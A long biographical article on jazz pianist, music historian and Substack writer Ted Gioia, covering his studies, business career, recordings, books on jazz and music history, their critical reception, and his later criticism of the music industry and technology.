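# Ted Gioia: jazz pianist, music historian and technology critic

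## Studies, jazz piano and business work to the 1990s

Ted Gioia (born 1957) is an American jazz pianist and music historian. Since 2021 he has written The Honest Broker, a newsletter on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. He often uses it to criticize technology companies and AI. Readers have some reason to care what he thinks, because he has worked in Silicon Valley and has spent his life studying music, which generative AI (software trained on existing works that produces new text, images or music on request) can now make. In *Ted Gioia on Music as Cultural Cloud Storage (Ep. 79)*, a Conversations with Tyler podcast interview about his 2019 history of music, he was already discussing why AI would never create the perfect songs.

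### Hawthorne, Stanford and Oxford

Much of the record of his early life comes from Gioia himself, directly or through interviewers. He grew up in a Sicilian-Mexican household in Hawthorne, California, a working-class town near the Los Angeles airport. The family had a piano because an uncle, also called Ted, had bought one shortly before he died in a plane crash at 27. Cynthia Haven tells the story in Stanford Magazine's *Changing His Tune* (2007), the fullest independent profile of his early career. Gioia told her that classical music had the sophistication he wanted but no room to improvise, and that rock lacked depth. He said of hearing a live band at a jazz club when he was 16, "Within ten seconds, I knew this was what I wanted to do."

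In a 2016 interview with the Boston jazz blog Brilliant Corners, Gioia estimated that he spent around 10,000 hours at the piano between the ages of 15 and 25, or a little under three hours a day for ten years. The round total may be inexact, but the span matters more because it covers high school, Stanford, Oxford and most of business school. He took three degrees in those years, none of them in music.

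Gioia never had a jazz teacher. In a tribute to the pianist Jessica Williams, he recalls trying to hire her as one while he was in college. Williams said she had no method to teach, so he proposed to watch her play, stop her now and then, and copy what she had just done. She agreed on condition that he supply the piano, drive her both ways and hold the lesson at about three in the morning. He was spending the summer with his parents, more than an hour's drive from her home, and the lesson never happened.

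He studied English at Stanford and graduated in 1979. According to *Biography*, the official account on his website, he took the degree with honors and distinction, edited the literary magazine *Sequoia* and played on the quiz team that beat Yale in a televised national final. He also wrote about music for the student newspaper, the *Stanford Daily*. He told Haven he did it because reviewers got free records. As a junior, years before Stanford employed him to teach jazz, he taught his first course on the subject through a special undergraduate program that Art Barnes of the music department sponsored.

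After Stanford, Gioia studied Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford on a scholarship, which he supplemented by playing jazz. He took a first, the highest class of degree. According to his biography, a dozen Rhodes Scholars in his program "only got a second" that year.

In a November 2023 essay, *Why I Ran Away from Philosophy Because of Sam Bankman-Fried*, Gioia explains why he dropped philosophy after that. He writes that his professors were "erudite and devoted teachers" but that what they taught disillusioned him and eventually drove him away from analytic philosophy, the style that dominates British and American departments. He sees the same outlook in effective altruism, a movement with Oxford origins that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, was its best-known donor.

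The essay's central argument is a deliberately grotesque example. If only the total of pleasure counts, a grandmother with few years and little pleasure ahead of her should be sold to sex traffickers who could use her to please many customers, because selling her would produce more pleasure overall. This is a version of a standard objection to utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that the right act is the one producing the most happiness overall. The objection has some force against the crudest form of that doctrine, in which nobody has rights, but much less against effective altruists in general. A utilitarian would reply that the total must also include the grandmother's suffering and the fear such a practice would cause, and many effective altruists accept limits on what one may do for the sake of a good result.

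Gioia also writes as though utilitarianism were part of analytic philosophy, which it isn't. Within days, a former concert soloist who dislikes utilitarianism as much as he does made a related point in The Music Salon's *Ted Gioia and Philosophy* (2023). The blogger wrote that blaming Oxford is "just a bit unfair", since Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian, is at Princeton, and utilitarianism's best critic was the Oxford-educated G. E. M. Anscombe. Her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" helped revive virtue ethics, the tradition that goes back to Aristotle and starts from good character.

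The essay has another weakness as autobiography, because Gioia wrote it some forty years after the events and with a fresh scandal in mind. He had sounded warmer in 2007, when he told Haven that English and philosophy had been "very good preparation" for the way he wanted to write about music. Both statements can be true, since he may have rejected the doctrines but kept the training.

### Consulting, Sola and Sand Hill Road

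Gioia returned to California for an MBA at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. He and Stanford Magazine both date the degree to 1983, though some reference works say 1984.

For the next several years he worked in both business and music, and the business work paid for the music. In a reminiscence about the bandleader Count Basie, Gioia describes sharing a $600-a-month apartment near the Stanford campus after he finished the degree. He did much of his work on Sand Hill Road in Menlo Park, where Silicon Valley's venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, have their offices. His ten-minute drive home went through the campus, so he stopped there daily to look for an available piano. He had no official connection with the university then, but he knew where to find almost every playable piano. He was also performing regularly, writing for what he calls "obscure periodicals" and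 working on a book.

One evening a Chicago booking agency telephoned Gioia, and for a moment he thought it wanted to send him on tour. The caller had mistaken him for a concert promoter and was offering him the Count Basie band, which had an open night in Northern California. Gioia played along, saying the saxophones could squeeze into his kitchen and the trumpets into one of the bedrooms.

Gioia's employers in business included the strategy consulting firms Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey. Stanford Magazine confirms the first job, and his own biography lists the second. He then joined Sola International, a maker of eyeglass lenses. According to Haven, he helped manage a leveraged buyout there (a purchase made largely with borrowed money, which the company's earnings repay) and an IPO (a company's first sale of shares to the public).

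The figures here come from Covell's company history, *Sola International Inc*. Sola began with nine optical technicians in a garage in Adelaide, Australia, who helped pioneer plastic lenses. The British glassmaker Pilkington bought the company in 1979, but by the end of the 1980s it was deep in debt and had to start selling its side businesses. In September 1993 AEA Investors, a firm that pooled the money of retired chief executives, set up a partnership in Menlo Park and paid $315 million for Sola. It was a good moment to buy, since Sola earned ten times as much on its progressive lenses (bifocals without a visible seam) as on ordinary ones. Sola's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange in February 1995, and the offering raised $81 million.

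Covell does not mention Gioia, so Gioia's personal role in either deal is hard to judge. Both his biography and Haven's profile say he "helped", which could mean a lot or a little. The larger claims about his business career come only from his biography: projects in 25 countries, dozens of multimillion-dollar deals, and the management of businesses with revenues of up to $200 million. These are plausible enough for a senior manager at a company the size of Sola, which reported sales of $387.7 million soon after the listing, but the biography does not name the businesses.

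The best-known detail of this period is the piano Gioia kept in his office. He told Haven he was "the only executive on Sand Hill Road" who had one, and his biography describes him as the "guy with the piano in his office". Both accounts come from Gioia himself, but they are plausible, since he had spent years looking for practice rooms on his way home.

### The Stanford jazz program

In 1986 Gioia joined Stanford's music department, whose star was the tenor saxophonist Stan Getz. Getz taught small ensembles, theory and jazz history as artist-in-residence, and played four sold-out concerts a year to support the program.

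Writers describe Gioia's part in creating that program differently. Duke University Press's author's note calls him "one of the founders". Haven wrote that he "helped launch" it, and Weeks (2019), in *From Religion To Raves*, a piece for the Texas public broadcaster KERA, wrote that he "helped establish" it. Gioia's own biography is more careful, saying he "worked to establish a formal jazz studies program". A 2017 version, on EKU Chautauqua's *Ted Gioia* page for a university lecture series, adds that he did so with the music department and stayed on the faculty for several years.

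The dates show that Gioia did not start jazz teaching at Stanford. According to DownBeat's *DB Jazz Education Hall of Fame Award*, the saxophonist Jim Nadel launched the Stanford Jazz Workshop, a summer school, in 1972, when Gioia was 14. According to Haven, Nadel and Gioia started the workshop together, but that must be wrong, at least about its origin. Nadel also brought Getz to the campus for a week in 1982. The regular university program was separate, but it too had a name and a famous teacher before Gioia arrived. Getz became artist-in-residence in the music department's Program in Jazz in 1985, according to Stanford University News Service's *Stanford jazz concerts planned in memory of saxophonist Getz*. By the time Getz died in June 1991, Nadel was coordinator of jazz studies.

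The 1991 release does not mention Gioia, but the omission means little because the release was about Getz and the memorial concerts. Gioia probably joined the young program around its second year and helped turn it into a formal course of study. That would make him an early builder of the program, and a co-founder only in a loose sense. He has been generous in his praise of Nadel, and told DownBeat in 2015 that Stanford should put up a statue of him.

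### Recordings

Gioia recorded his first album, *The End of the Open Road*, in these years at the Music Annex, a studio in Menlo Park. Eddie Moore played drums and Larry Grenadier, who had studied at Nadel's summer workshop, played bass. The record came out in 1988, a few months after Gioia's first book, *The Imperfect Art*. By his own count, more than 500 American radio stations played the album. He released a second trio album, *Tango Cool*, in 1990 and *The City Is a Chinese Vase* in 1998, but his biography doesn't list the players or any reviews for either.

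The saxophonist Mark Lewis, who performed and recorded with Gioia in the 1980s and 1990s, told Haven that Gioia's playing was introspective and harmonically advanced, "in a Bill Evans frame of mind". Evans's quiet, densely harmonized trio records shaped much of later jazz piano. Lewis also called Gioia's music "cerebral", with "a lot of tender emotion to it as well". As a colleague, Lewis was hardly a neutral judge, but his description fits what other listeners told Gioia about the solo pieces on the first album.

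Gioia also produced records for other West Coast musicians, including the saxophonist John Handy and the vibraphonist Bobby Hutcherson. He nearly produced one for Jessica Williams, with whom he shared a drummer, Bud Spangler, for part of the 1980s. Arthritis ended his playing career. The symptoms later went away, but he was afraid of bringing the pain back, and by then writing took up most of his time. He continued to play for pleasure.

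One of the solo pieces, "A Sunday Waltz", was later featured in *Better Call Saul*. In *How My Music Got Featured in 'Better Call Saul'*, Gioia explains that in the mid-1980s he kept writing slow, pictorial music, including this waltz, that he could not use with a jazz band. He once played it at Getz's house while Getz was having a massage. Getz liked it and suggested that he bring a rhythm section over so that they could play some of his tunes together. Gioia thought it would be presumptuous to accept and never did. At the 1986 session he had some studio time left after the band went home, so he recorded the waltz alone.

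People told him the piece sounded like Vince Guaraldi, who wrote the music for the Charlie Brown television specials. He was not entirely pleased, because he saw himself as closer to the pianists Ahmad Jamal and Denny Zeitlin and thought a Charlie Brown sound would have ruined his standing among jazz musicians. Radio stations and clubs also had no place for such a piece, and he forgot about it.

Meanwhile, a larger company bought the album's label. The recordings then changed hands again (through a bankruptcy, Gioia heard) and ended up in the catalog of the late producer Bob Shad. When a distributor asked about selling the album in Japan, Gioia had to trace the owner himself. His search put him in touch with Shad's granddaughter, Mia Apatow, who thought the music would suit film and television. In July 2022 the waltz played for about a minute in the final season of the AMC crime drama *Better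 Call Saul*, in a scene where the drug boss Gus Fring sits in a restaurant listening to the pianist.

Jerome Weeks reported on the broadcast the next day in KERA News' *Thirty years later, Texas music critic hears his waltz* (2022). He introduced Gioia as better known for his books. Gioia told him he had no plans to return to performing and was treating the minute on television as "a one-time thing".

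## The books on jazz and the history of music, 1988 to 2021

In an interview with Jared Henderson for The Honest Broker's podcast, Gioia recalled starting his first book, *The Imperfect Art*, on the day he left the philosophy program at Oxford. A prominent agent told him it was "not a real jazz book", and much of it is indeed philosophy. Oxford University Press published it in 1988, while Gioia was teaching at Stanford.

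### Judging music that nobody can revise

He had set out the core of his argument a year earlier in a Hudson Review essay, *Jazz: The Aesthetics of Imperfection* (1987). He wrote that critics routinely call jazz an art, but the qualities usually praised in aesthetics (form, symmetry, balance) depend on planning, and an improviser can plan very little and take nothing back. He asked the reader to imagine T. S. Eliot making up new poems in front of an audience every night, or Matisse painting canvas after canvas in two or three minutes each. Jazz musicians work like this all the time, and their colleagues and fans look down on them if they repeat themselves. In 1978 a critic complained that the pianist Ray Bryant had played a blues note for note as he had recorded it about fifteen years earlier, while admitting that it was fine blues piano.

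To explain why anyone should prefer improvised music to music its composer had time to revise, Gioia first distinguishes two ways of giving a work form. An architect uses what Gioia calls the blueprint method and settles every detail before building starts. An improviser uses the retrospective method. He can't see what is coming, but he can shape the next phrase to fit what he has just played. Gioia's example is Charlie Parker's solo on "Embraceable You", which opens with a five-note phrase that Parker keeps reusing in new ways. A few minutes later Parker recorded a second take with a completely different solo, which is decent evidence that he hadn't worked out the first one beforehand.

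Gioia also needed a standard for telling good improvisation from bad. In The Common Reader's summary, he proposed to judge the music by whether it expresses a perspective unique to the musician. This standard is hard to apply, because a dull solo may accurately express a dull player's perspective. The retrospective method seems the stronger half of the theory, since a listener can check it against a recording.

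The philosopher Andy Hamilton says Gioia apparently coined the phrase "aesthetics of imperfection", but thinks he was too apologetic about imperfection. For Gioia, mistakes are a consequence of taking risks, and moments of rare beauty make up for them. Hamilton's *The Aesthetics of Imperfection Reconceived* (2020) treats imperfection as a good in itself, like a mark that makes a bowl more valuable in Japanese wabi-sabi. His ideal musician welcomes a broken-down drum kit or an apparent wrong note as something to respond to. Hamilton also denies that improvising is riskier than performing a written piece, and wants the theory to cover all performance. He is probably right about the risk, since playing a difficult concerto is risky too. But he and Gioia are closer on mistakes than he suggests, because a musician who builds on what has already been played can turn a slip into material for the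 next phrase. The idea has since grown into a small academic field. Cheyne's *Imperfectionist Aesthetics, Broadening the Field and Clarifying the Definition* introduces a 2022 collection that applies it to cities and architecture as well as music, and includes chapters by both Gioia and Hamilton.

### The jazz histories

In *West Coast Jazz* (1992), Gioia tried to restore the reputation of California's modern jazz from 1945 to 1960. Many critics had dismissed it as a cool, polite and mostly white style. Gioia took Dave Brubeck and Chet Baker seriously, but placed them in a much larger scene that included Central Avenue, the center of Black nightlife in Los Angeles, and forceful players such as Dexter Gordon and Hampton Hawes.

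By then Sheldon Meyer, an editor at Oxford University Press, had commissioned a bigger book from Gioia, a full history of jazz to replace Marshall Stearns's *The Story of Jazz*, which the press had published in 1956. Gioia describes the commission in *How Jazz Was Declared Dead—Then Came Roaring Back to Life*, a 2021 newsletter post. He asked for four or five years to write the book and got them. *The History of Jazz* appeared in 1997, a few days after his 40th birthday.

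In *Re-revising 'The History of Jazz'*, an interview for NPR, Weiner (2021) asked Gioia how he writes a book of that size. He told her his first rule is that "you must control the narrative or it will control you". He settles the structure before he writes anything, because he thinks nobody can get from the empirical evidence alone to a finished book. This is sensible advice for a survey with thousands of musicians, but it makes the book depend heavily on having the right structure.

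Gioia most distrusts histories structured as steady progress, in which each generation takes the music two steps further. This looks like a change of mind. In the 1987 essay he described jazz as moving, as though by a law of entropy, from mostly written music toward Keith Jarrett's solo concerts, where Jarrett composed nothing in advance. In 2021 he told Weiner that jazz is messy and that its trends often go back and forth.

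Gioia updated and expanded the book in 2011 and again in 2021. For the third edition he went through it sentence by sentence, cut very little and added three main things. He gave more space to jazz outside the United States, especially in London, where he now found musicians who hardly needed to worry about New York. He wrote more about women, including Alice Coltrane, whom he had left out of earlier editions even though he discussed her husband, John. He also described a new exchange between jazz and pop, citing David Bowie, Lady Gaga and Kendrick Lamar. When Weiner said she had trouble finding jazz-funk and the fusion of jazz with R&B in the book, he called the criticism fair.

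In the new edition, Gioia also responds to a decade of claims that jazz was dead. In 2012 The Atlantic had run a favorable review of one of his books under the headline "The End of Jazz". Gioia answers that many of the periodicals that had declared jazz dead were now announcing its revival. Some jazz old-timers disliked this new popularity, but he writes that complaints from entrenched insiders are "almost always a sign that something important is underway". He had based a history of music on that idea two years earlier.

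*The History of Jazz*, his third book, changed Gioia's career. He told Henderson that his publishers expected each of his first two books to sell between 5,000 and 10,000 copies, and that *The Imperfect Art* sold a few thousand at first. He said the third sold "hundreds of thousands", including translations. Weiner puts the figure at more than 100,000, and the translations may explain the difference. Either number is unusually high for a university press. The success also helped his earlier work. Almost forty years after *The Imperfect Art* came out, he sold two translations of it within twelve months. He doubts that a young writer could follow the same path now, because publishers want a first book that might sell 50,000 copies or more.

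*Delta Blues* (2008) is about Mississippi musicians such as Charley Patton, Son House and Robert Johnson, who in Gioia's view revolutionized American music from one of the poorest parts of the country. The New York Times named it one of the year's 100 notable books.

*The Jazz Standards* (2012) is a more practical book. As a young pianist, Gioia was embarrassed at jam sessions because he didn't know the tunes, and he had no list to learn them from. So he wrote one, arranged alphabetically. Each entry gives a short account of a song and recommends recordings, more than 2,000 in all. Dennis Drabelle, who reviewed the book for the Washington Post, found it hard to quarrel with Gioia's knowledge of the repertoire, but complained that the entry on "I Can't Give You Anything but Love" leaves out *Bringing Up Baby*, the Howard Hawks comedy in which the song is prominent.

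### Music as a "change agent"

At the start of the 1990s, according to his own biography, Gioia declared that from then on he would study music as "a source of enchantment and a change agent in human life". This meant asking less about how good a piece is and more about what it does to people. He told Weiner that performers used to fascinate him but that he had become more interested in listeners. The research took him into anthropology, neuroscience, folklore and ornithology, and he says it lasted more than 25 years.

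Gioia published three related books before 2019. *Work Songs* (2006) is about the music people have made while hunting, herding, sailing and doing other labor. In *Healing Songs*, published the same year, he asked whether music can improve health. He says he began with no fixed view and found that music can do things "beyond our ability to explain them". That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an unexplained effect may still be small. In *Love Songs* (2015), he argued that many of the innovations in love songs came from Africa and the Middle East.

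All three books and *The Imperfect Art* won the Deems Taylor Award for writing on music, given by the performing rights society ASCAP and its foundation. Gioia lists the four awards in his biography, and *The Outsiders and Outcasts Who Made Music Great*, a 2019 review in RealClearBooks, gives the same total. Gioia also lists a Virgil Thomson Award, but by 2016 the ASCAP Foundation was giving its prizes under the joint name Deems Taylor/Virgil Thomson, so this may be one of the four counted again. In 2017 the Jazz Journalists Association gave him its lifetime achievement award.

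### *Music: A Subversive History*

Gioia condensed the three song books into *Music: A Subversive History* (2019) and widened the scope to run from the Big Bang to electronic dance music. He calls the book "almost a manifesto". It is nearly 500 pages long and contains no musical notation.

Gioia starts from the claim that new music usually comes from outsiders: slaves, refugees, foreigners and the poor. In The Brooklyn Rail's *Music* (2019), George Grella recounts the book's example of the Lydian and Phrygian modes, which the Greeks named after two peoples they enslaved and used as musicians. Port cities such as New Orleans also matter, because strangers meet there and hear each other's songs.

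Authorities then try to stop the music. Gioia thinks they have good reason to be afraid, because songs are closely linked to sex, violence and trance, and bind groups together. He points out that people who listen to music in a group release oxytocin, a hormone that makes them more trusting. This bonding can serve a revolution or a family, and it served the Nazis, who had their own anthem.

When suppression fails, institutions adopt the music in a cleaned-up form. As the reviewer for the Catholic magazine America (2020) summarizes the pattern, elites reject the important musicians of their own day, then sanitize and elevate them after death. Gioia finds the same pattern in whole genres. Sappho made the lyric song a way to express personal feeling, and little more than a century later Pindar was using it to praise the deeds of great men.

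Finally, Gioia argues, institutions write the history. "The real history of music is not respectable," he writes, but the institutions credit respectable men and leave out the slaves and women who came first, along with the magic and the murder.

Gioia gives the largest share of the blame to Pythagoras, who described musical intervals as ratios of numbers. He calls Pythagoras the most important person in the history of music, but says his innovation may have done as much harm as good. According to Gioia, Greeks believed that songs held magical power until Pythagorean theory turned music into a rational science around 500 BC. He sees the same spirit in drum machines, Auto-Tune and digital music generally, and calls the Pythagorean system the first algorithm in Western music.

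### A test case: the troubadours

The troubadours, who sang of courtly love in southern France from about 1100, are a good test of Gioia's account because the conventional story is the reverse of his. The first troubadour whose name we know, William IX of Aquitaine, was a duke. If he and other noblemen invented the style, one of the great innovations in European song came from the top of society.

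Gioia answers that William borrowed it, a theory he explained to Lydia Perović of The WholeNote, a Canadian music magazine, at the end of 2019. In Muslim Spain, enslaved women known as *qiyan* worked as singers, and Gioia thinks the troubadours probably took the image of the lover as a slave from them. William's father had fought the Muslims in Spain, but William absorbed their culture.

This shows that William could have heard such songs. Gioia says the early troubadours "almost certainly" did, but the short distance and the wars of William's father don't justify that much confidence. *Love Songs* gives better evidence in its discussion of the *muwashshah*, an Arabic verse form whose closing lines were sometimes in the local vernacular. Poets in Spain were evidently mixing the two song cultures. But Roman love poets had also called themselves slaves to their mistresses, so William did not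 need an Arabic source for the idea.

Gioia's argument about resistance is stronger. The church condemned popular songs for about a thousand years, and almost no secular songs in the European vernaculars survive from before the troubadours. He infers that people must have been singing them, since the church wouldn't have kept condemning songs nobody sang. That's reasonable, but we can't use lost songs to establish who invented what.

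So the case depends almost entirely on whether William learned from slaves. If he did, everything fits, including the duke's getting the credit, but otherwise the troubadours are a counterexample. The evidence makes Gioia's version possible, perhaps likely, but he needs stronger evidence to establish a universal pattern. The blues, which he offers as perhaps his most powerful test case, is much easier to defend because its Black originators left recordings.

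### The reviews

Many reviewers liked the book. Grella called it "scintillating" and thought it was the first history for general readers to combine evolution with magic. In an extract on the review site Book Marks, Michael Dirda of the Washington Post wrote that he could not speak highly enough of it. He also expected academics to "pooh-pooh" parts of it, and thought they should.

The most common complaint was that Gioia's pattern is true but familiar. David Hajdu wrote in The New York Times' *Beethoven Was the Johnny Rotten of His Day* that subverting norms has always been normal for musicians. He added that Alex Ross, Elijah Wald, Ann Powers and others had already written music history without the timidity that Gioia attacks. Library Journal's reviewer also said the idea wasn't new, and the critic in PopMatters' *Music History, the Conspiracy Theory* found nothing subversive in the book.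 These objections weaken Gioia's claims to originality more than they weaken the pattern itself.

The veteran rock critic Robert Christgau made a more serious version of the point in *The History of Music -- All of It -- in 400-plus Pages*, a 2019 review for the Los Angeles Times. He accepts that music has roots in hunting, battle, healing and procreation, but says that so does every other human activity. He thinks the same of innovators whom the establishment first shuns and then absorbs: "That's how human progress works". If he is right, Gioia has described something real without showing that it is special to music. Christgau also listed omissions, including the wandering jongleurs who sang in medieval taverns. That omission is odd, because they would have given Gioia a humbler and much nearer source for troubadour song. Still, Christgau learned plenty from the book and went on to read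 *Love Songs*, which he found "gripping". In his biography, Gioia quotes only the praise from Christgau's opening sentence.

Hajdu's best objection is that Gioia celebrates Robert Johnson but gives little space to Ma Rainey, Bessie Smith and the other women who made the blues a major force a decade before Johnson recorded. Gioia treats them mainly as singers who, with many helpers, turned the music into a commercial property. Hajdu replies that commercial success does not make their sexual defiance less radical. This is a problem for Gioia's theory, which tends to put innovation first and the market later, because these women were outsiders who innovated and sold records at the same time. *Music* (2020), a favorable review in Jazz Journal, raises a similar difficulty about dates. Gioia credits the troubadours with making the audience an arbiter of taste, while the reviewer thinks the rise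 of professional entertainment from the 17th century mattered more.

Jeremiah Lawson, an essayist for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, criticized Gioia's evidence. Gioia writes that by the time of Augustine, in the late fourth century, music had been almost completely reduced to mathematics. Lawson points out that Gioia never quotes Augustine's treatise *De Musica* or mentions that Augustine left it unfinished. The six surviving books are full of counting because they deal with rhythm and poetic meter. Augustine meant to write six more on melody.

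Lawson's argument about Pythagoras is even stronger. In legend, Pythagoras used songs to heal people and calm angry drunks, and the ancients believed that his ratios tuned the soul to the heavens. They saw number as a kind of magic, so magic and mathematics can't be clearly separated into the opposing sides that Gioia describes. Lawson overstates his case when he says Gioia presents the whole history of tuning as a conspiracy to impose totalitarian rule. But he seems to be right about Augustine and Pythagoras, and much of the book's argument about how music lost its magic depends on them.

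Gioia defended his method in the WholeNote interview, though he was answering musicologists in general rather than these reviewers. He blamed their resistance to comparing cultures on overspecialization, "groupthink", and a habit from the days when scholars were first describing each tradition. He said neuroscientists and psychologists were finding universals in music while old-school professors ignored them. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects cross-cultural history on principle, but it doesn't address Augustine. It is also risky, because a historian who believes that establishments always resist the truth can take their criticism as a sign that he is right.

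When Perović pressed him on the idea of an early matriarchy, Gioia declined to give a verdict and said his main concern was "reconstructing facts and the sequence of events". He told her that people who theorize without historical data are building castles in the air. This is in some tension with what he told Weiner two years later about settling the structure first. Most historians do some of both, but a history of all music depends more on its structure, and the critics found gaps in his account of American music as well as in the ancient chapters.

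He took the argument further in *Music to Raise the Dead*, on what he calls the secret origins of musicology. He serialized the book himself on Substack instead of going to Oxford or Basic Books. By April 2023 he had reached the fifth of eleven chapters, according to *Ted Gioia continues to say musicology originated in the study of spells*, by the blogger Wenatchee the Hatchet (2023).

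## From self-publishing to The Honest Broker and the criticism of technology

Gioia began to leave mainstream publishing long before he joined Substack. In an interview with the novelist Eleanor Anstruther, he said he first self-published an essay online in August 2007, and that dozens of readers around the world emailed him within 24 hours. Nothing like that had happened when he wrote for the New York Times, where readers sent their letters to the editor. From December 2007 until 2010 he also ran jazz.com, a website of jazz reviews and essays. Over about ten years he set up five homemade sites and put more than 400 essays on them. He wrote these unpaid and never looked for advertisers or sponsors, because other work paid his bills. He dropped his agent and gradually stopped pitching to editors.

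When Gioia started on Substack in 2021, he had been doing much the same thing for years without the income. He told Jared Henderson that he has since refused all freelance work unless he could also publish the piece on Substack.

### The honest broker

The newsletter's name comes from advice Gioia says he received about thirty years before he started it. In *How I Became the Honest Broker*, he writes that he was in a remote Chinese province, trying to set up an operation for one of the richest men in Hong Kong, and his contacts were giving him conflicting advice. Late one night in a hotel bar, a drunk Australian who had spent most of his life in Asia told him to forget the officials, lawyers and bankers and find "the Honest Broker". The man said every city had at least one such person, whom everyone trusted even if they held no official position. These brokers introduced strangers to the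 right people without taking part in the deal. They often refused payment, though they might ask for a favor years later. Gioia says he found one, who solved his problem.

He names neither the province nor anyone involved, so nobody can check the story. It is mainly interesting for how he used it when he was starting out as a critic, apparently around 1990, since he mentions a new book by Stanley Crouch. He saw music critics copying press releases, accepting gifts and trading good reviews for access to stars. Academics wrote to get tenure, and some reviewers seemed to write for other reviewers. He decided that a critic should be a go-between who works for the reader and wants nothing else from the transaction. This led him to ask whether readers would enjoy the music he recommended, which he says had never occurred to him before.

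Gioia also wanted to avoid what he calls the Clement Greenberg problem. Greenberg, an art critic, did very well by championing Jackson Pollock and the other abstract expressionists. Gioia thinks later critics learned from this that announcing a revolution was the most profitable move, and in music someone was announcing one every few weeks.

### Money and readers

A subscription to The Honest Broker costs $6 a month. Gioia told Anstruther that he was writing about three articles a week, usually two free ones and one that only paying readers could finish. He wants writers to earn money, but free articles reach more people. His sign-up page showed over 118,000 subscribers in April 2024. Substack's totals include free readers, so we can't work out his income from this figure, but every thousand paying readers would bring in $72,000 a year before fees. In *The Rushfield Lunch*, Richard Rushfield,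 who covers Hollywood for the newsletter The Ankler, calls The Honest Broker Substack's "absolute must-read".

The podcast began when Gioia messaged Henderson, a YouTuber who also writes on Substack. Henderson assumed the message was fake. The two had lunch and talked for a few hours, and Gioia proposed that Henderson host an interview show under the newsletter's name. Gioia's only rule was that Henderson find the most interesting guests he could.

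Living on subscriptions removes some of the temptations that worried Gioia as a young critic. He gave Anstruther a list of 21 reasons why writers lie, and several do not apply to a writer with no editor, advertisers or academic post. But the list also includes telling readers what they want to hear and getting more clicks, and a newsletter writer has at least as much reason as a newspaper columnist to do both.

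### From old songs to algorithms

For a long time, editors wanted Gioia to write only about jazz. On Substack he could choose his own subjects, and his articles on other topics reached more people than the jazz ones. He came to write about technology through the music business.

In *Is Old Music Killing New Music?*, which The Atlantic adapted in January 2022, he reported, citing the music analytics firm MRC Data, that old songs made up 70 percent of the American music market and that the market for new ones was shrinking. Investment firms were bidding for the catalogs of stars in their seventies and eighties, and record labels were buying old songs with money they would once have spent launching new artists. Gioia did not blame the musicians. He listens to two or three hours of new music a day and thinks plenty of it is outstanding.

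He blamed the companies and their software. He wrote that the algorithms that recommend songs are feedback loops, because they promote new songs that sound nearly identical to a listener's old favorites and leave out anything much different. The labels could have developed new technology themselves, but they let Silicon Valley take most of the profits from music in this century. Gioia recognized the mistake from his consulting days, when almost every large company he analyzed spent too much on defending its old business. He still expected a happy ending, for the reason he had given in *Music: A Subversive History*. Rock and roll and hip-hop came from poor places that executives weren't watching, and he thought the next musical revolution would too.

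Synchtank, a music-rights company, said the essay caused "an equal measure of debate and incredulity". The Atlantic version was among the documents for a House Judiciary Committee hearing that February.

The numbers don't show as much as Gioia thinks. MRC Data counts a song as old 18 months after its release, so the 70 percent includes a lot of recent pop. Gioia doubts that people are mostly playing songs from the year before last, and says that even this would be a rebuke to an industry obsessed with the latest thing, but he gives no breakdown by age. He also treats it as bad news that the top 200 tracks had fallen below 5 percent of all streams, half their share three years earlier. People may simply have been listening to a wider range of songs, which should please a critic who champions unknown musicians. According to the headline of the trade report that Gioia links to in the Atlantic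 version, hits have less reach because songs of middling popularity are growing.

Spencer Kornhaber, a critic at The Atlantic, raised another doubt after visiting Gioia at home in Texas for *Worst-Ever Era of American Pop Culture?* (2025). Kornhaber grew up playing his parents' records in the 1990s, when nobody counted those plays, whereas Spotify counts every one. Gioia replied that nobody he knew in his generation listened to their parents' music. That may be true of people who grew up with rock and roll, but it doesn't show that listeners in the 2020s differ from Kornhaber in the 1990s. Later figures support Gioia better than his reply does. New releases made up only a little more than a quarter of the albums Americans consumed in 2024, and the share of streams going to older albums keeps rising. Better counting can explain why that share is high, but not why it keeps growing.

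During the visit, Gioia played Kornhaber a video by Glass Beams, a masked Australian band, and said nobody had heard of them. The video had nearly a million plays. When Kornhaber looked again a few months later, it had more than six million, and a user had thanked the algorithms in the top comment.

Other critics argued that creativity had moved elsewhere. Alexander (2022), in *The Kids Are Alright*, replied that new music had "just changed form", and Kornhaber and others have pointed to memes, short videos and podcasts. A columnist in Asia Times accepts this but doesn't think it fully answers the complaint. The columnist argues that because films have become much cheaper to make, there should be more good new ones instead of sequels and remakes.

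### The bookstore under Google

In *I Presided at the Birth of Google*, Gioia turns from the music business to Silicon Valley. He admits at once that he was only hanging out downstairs from the company. In 1999 he lived a few blocks from 165 University Avenue in Palo Alto, where his friend Walter Martin ran Chimera Books and Music. Google moved in upstairs with six employees and hung a cheap plastic banner out of a back window. Gioia joked to Martin that he should stock some computer books. Martin, who translated Baudelaire in his spare time and kept about two thousand rare first editions in a locked room, was not amused. Google soon left because it needed more space, and Chimera also had to move because companies like Google had driven up the rent.

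Gioia draws three contrasts between Martin and Google. Martin turned down most of the books people offered him, while Google took in everything. Martin's books stayed valuable for centuries, but most data is worthless from the start. Google benefits from the glut because people need help to find anything in it. Martin put his values ahead of profit, whereas Google, in Gioia's view, put financial returns first, which led it to mass surveillance and search results stuffed with advertisements.

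The first contrast is unfair to Google, because it beat its rivals by ranking pages better, and ranking is a kind of selection. Gioia also writes that the company put "Do No Evil" in its code of conduct in 2000 and eliminated the idea entirely in 2018. The motto was "Don't be evil", and in 2018 Google removed it from the code's opening but left it in the last line. His point about advertising is stronger. A company that sells ads has a reason to make its results worse for the person searching, so by Gioia's own standard Google is no longer an honest broker.

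### Seven hypotheses about progress

In January 2024 Gioia generalized the argument in *I Ask Seven Heretical Questions About Progress*. The essay ends with seven hypotheses, which a sympathetic blogger reproduced in full in *Ted Gioia believes that progress stopped in 2015* (2024). Gioia defines progress as better lives and human flourishing, so new technology and lower costs count as progress only when they lead to these. He accepts that both once did, and that falling costs raised millions of people out of poverty. But he thinks that in the last decade new technology has harmed the people who use it most, while cost-cutting has made products worse and the elite richer. A chart puts the turning point at about 2015.

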